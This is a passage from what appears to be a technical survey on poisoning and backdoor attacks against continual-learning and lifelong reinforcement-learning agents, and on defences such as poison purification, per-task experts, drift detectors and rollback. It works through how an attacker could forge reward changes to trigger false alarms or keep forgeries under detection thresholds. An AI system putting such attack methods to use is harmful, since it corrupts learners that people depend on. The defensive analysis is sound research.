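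MASTER comes closest to covering both cases. Wei and colleagues list a corruption bound for it of $\sqrt{T} + C^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, which is about 1,800 for the 50 false episodes, but the bound assumes that the uncorrupted task never changes. None of these papers gives a guarantee for an agent that meets both real and forged changes in its lifetime, and the two-armed example shows that no such guarantee is possible unless the agent has some outside information. The ability to adapt can't replace that information. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* gives an attack that steers learners built for changing rewards, while altering the rewards about as little as any attack can when the attacker doesn't know the victim's algorithm.

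### Which attacks on a task sequence a learner can survive

Hu and Duan studied a sequence of tasks directly in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, presented at ICML in 2026. Their learner isn't a reinforcement learning agent. It fits a model to one data set after another and, as in elastic weight consolidation, pays a penalty for moving away from its previous weights:

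$$w_t = \arg\min_w \left\{ \text{error of } w \text{ on task } t + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|w - w_{t-1}\|^2_{H_t} \right\}$$

The defence is the choice of the matrix $H_t$, which sets how strongly the learner resists change in each direction. The attacker knows the current model and adds a disturbance to the data of $K$ of the $T$ tasks. The mean squared size of the disturbance in each task is at most $M$.

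Hu and Duan classify attacks in three ways. An attack is frequent if $K$ grows in proportion to $T$, and infrequent if $K$ stays below some fixed number. It is unbounded if $M$ grows at least as fast as $T$. It is shifted if the disturbance has a consistent direction, and non-shifted if it is noise that averages to zero.

| Attack | Can the learner still converge on the right model? |
|---|---|
| Frequent and shifted, even if bounded | No guarantee possible |
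| Frequent and unbounded | No guarantee possible |
| Infrequent, even if unbounded and shifted | Yes, with error of order $K^2/T$ |
| Frequent, bounded and non-shifted | Yes, with error of order $M/T$ in the case they solve |

The proof for frequent shifted attacks needs only a model with a single weight. Let $w^*$ be the right value, let the attacker add the same shift $\Delta$ to every task, and let $c_t$, between 0 and 1, be the share of its old weight that the learner keeps at task $t$. The average error after $T$ tasks is

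$$\Delta + \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} c_t\right)(w_0 - w^* - \Delta)$$

where $w_0$ is the starting weight. A learner that goes on learning lets the product shrink to zero, and its error becomes $\Delta$. A learner that resists enough to keep the product above zero never fully loses its starting error, even if nobody attacks. With a right value of 0.6 and a shift of −0.2, the first learner settles on 0.4, as the agent in the two-armed example does if it believes the record.

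Hu and Duan explain the result by saying that frequent shifted attacks become statistically indistinguishable from legitimate changes of task. This is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't involve changes of task, since it assumes that every task has the same distribution. It also covers only learners that follow the update rule above. No learner could correct for the attack if every task carries the same shift, as in the proof. But if the attacker reached only a third of the tasks, a learner that took the median of its separate estimates might still come close to the truth.

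The defence against infrequent attacks looks for unusually large updates. A large update can come from a poisoned task damaging a good model, or from a clean task correcting a model that earlier poison had damaged. Hu and Duan therefore compute a score from the last two updates that cancels out the influence of everything before them. If the score jumps, one of the last two tasks is probably poisoned, and the learner discards both.

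The bound of $K^2/T$ means that a learner facing 20 poisoned tasks needs four times as many tasks overall as one facing 10 to reach the same accuracy. The bound is also inversely proportional to the accepted risk of false alarms, so cutting that risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent makes the bound ten times as large. In experiments that split CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks each and poisoned 10 of them, the defence detected every attack. On CIFAR-100 its accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked learner. The attacks had little visible effect on the undefended learner's accuracy, so someone monitoring only accuracy would have missed them.

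Discarding tasks is useless against frequent noise because too few would be left. Hu and Duan make the learner change less in the directions where noise would do the most harm, since a clever attacker concentrates its noise there. For a fixed noise budget, the error falls in proportion to $1/T$, the same rate as the older method they compare it with, but the error is smaller at any given time. They prove this for a special case in which the directions that need protection stay the same.

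This theory still assumes a much simpler setting than a lifelong agent faces. The convergence results are for linear regression, with an attacker who alters only the labels, and all the tasks share one correct model. Under that assumption, a large update is suspicious because no real change of task should cause one. But a delivery robot has to make a large update when it moves from a building with a fast north lift to one with a slow north lift. A robot's beliefs also affect what data it receives, unlike those of the regression learner.

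### Removing poison within a task

A defender can look for poison within a new task instead of comparing the task with old ones. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does this for image classifiers when an attacker has planted a backdoor in 5 per cent of each task's training images. A large pretrained, frozen network turns each image into a list of features, which the defence uses to split the images in each class into two clusters. Images that share a trigger tend to lie close together, so the defence treats the tighter cluster as suspicious and trains on the other. It then relabels the suspicious images and returns to the training set those whose effect on the classifier resembles that of a typical image of the same class.

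Each task also gets its own small network, called an expert, which the defence freezes once the task is over. At test time, an image goes to the expert whose classes it most resembles. The table shows what each part contributed on CIFAR-100, averaged over three runs:

| Version | Accuracy on clean images | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.2% | 0.08% |
| Without purification and relabelling | 89.9% | 27.5% |
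| Without separate experts | 35.0% | 0.10% |
| Without relabelling | 91.4% | 0.14% |

Purification therefore removes most of the backdoor, and the separate experts prevent forgetting. In the main tests, on three image datasets and three attacks, the trigger never worked more than 1.2 per cent of the time, and accuracy was at most 2.3 points lower than with clean training data. One of the attacks ties its trigger to the network's most stable neurons, as Guo and colleagues' latent backdoor does.

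The comparison with other methods is less reliable. Each figure comes from a single run, and Lin and colleagues trained their own method for six passes through the data, although the setting for all methods was one pass. In another test they report, relabelling raised accuracy from 61.8 to 90.7 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the last row of the table.

The frozen feature network helps the defender because the attacker hasn't tampered with it, and verified rewards would help in much the same way. The method also needs the poisoned samples to be a minority that looks different from the rest. If somebody blurred every image in a task, the method would have no clean images to compare them with. False rewards could also be hard to detect. When an attacker turns a third of arm A's successes into failures, each false failure looks exactly like a real one, so the agent has no features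 it can use to cluster them separately.

Using a separate expert for each building could keep poison from one building out of the weights for another, but it would also limit what a lifelong agent could learn in one building and use in the next. Lin and colleagues warn that freezing an expert preserves any backdoor that purification missed. The network also grows by about half a million parameters per task, so 1,000 tasks would add about 500 million to a shared network of about 86 million.

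### False alarms that restart exploration

Many methods for changing environments use a detector to decide when the learner should start again. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) states that most detectors of changing data ignore the possibility of an adversary, so an attacker can manipulate them. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes how an attacker can trigger a false alarm by inserting a false change during a stable period. A false change that coincides with a real one can slow the learner's adaptation, even if there is much less false data than real data.

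Both papers study classifiers that learn from a stream of examples. There seems to be no published test on a reinforcement learning agent, so what follows is inference. A false alarm could harm such an agent more than a classifier, because the agent would abandon a good policy and go back to exploring. Suppose a detector restarts exploration whenever the last 50 rewards from the preferred action average 0.2 below that action's earlier average. An attacker could trigger it by turning about 10 successes into failures. If exploration takes 1,000 steps and reduces reward by 0.2 per step, the agent loses 200 units of reward. The attacker could keep the agent exploring for the rest of its life by repeating this each time exploration ends, which would mean falsifying about 1 per cent of its rewards.

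Wei and Luo's guarantee doesn't rule out this kind of damage. If an attacker forges a brief change every 1,000 rounds for 100,000 rounds, the environment appears to change about 200 times, because each forgery looks like a change and then a change back. The bound on the agent's loss rises from about 316 to 4,480, though the actual loss might be smaller.

The designer could make the detector wait for more evidence or limit how often it may restart. Either would also delay the agent's response to real changes, and an attacker could exploit the delay by keeping its forgeries just below the threshold. Brunskill and Li's probing agent avoids part of the problem, because false rewards can't change its random choice of which tasks to explore fully.

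### Going back to a saved version

If the owner suspects that poison has already affected the agent, they can restore a version saved earlier. Hu and Duan's defence does this automatically whenever its score jumps. Because it discards two tasks at a time, each isolated attack also removes a clean task. With 10 poisoned tasks in 100, the learner could lose 10 of its 90 clean ones. An attacker who wanted only to stop the learner could poison every second task and let the detector catch it each time, and the learner would then keep nothing. (This would be a frequent attack, which the guarantee excludes.)

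In Hu and Duan's theory, a lost task does little harm, because every other task teaches the same model. A lifelong agent may have learned something in the discarded task that no other task could teach it. In the earlier example, relearning one building made 40 more of the robot's parcels late. Restoring a version from two buildings ago would therefore make 80 more late if the robot still had to work in both. If the suspected poison makes the robot late on an extra 20 per cent of trips, going back is worthwhile only if

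$$q \times 0.2 \times n > 80$$

where $q$ is the probability that the suspicion is right and $n$ is the number of trips the poison would otherwise affect. An owner who is certain should restore the old version if the poison would last for more than 400 trips. At even odds, the figure is 800. A shared model of the environment, like the one in Xu's recovery method, could make relearning cheaper and so lower both figures.

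The owner also has to decide which earlier version of the agent to restore. Detecting an attack doesn't reveal when it began, and a version from last month may already be poisoned. Older versions are more likely to be clean but have missed more real changes. Like the task-vector detector, Hu and Duan's score needs clear boundaries between tasks, which an agent that moves gradually from one task to another doesn't have.

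The loss needn't be permanent if the owner stores the suspect newer version instead of deleting it. The robot can work from the older version while somebody checks a dozen of the late deliveries. If they really were late, the change was real, and the owner can restore the newer version. The owner then loses only the reward from the trips in between.
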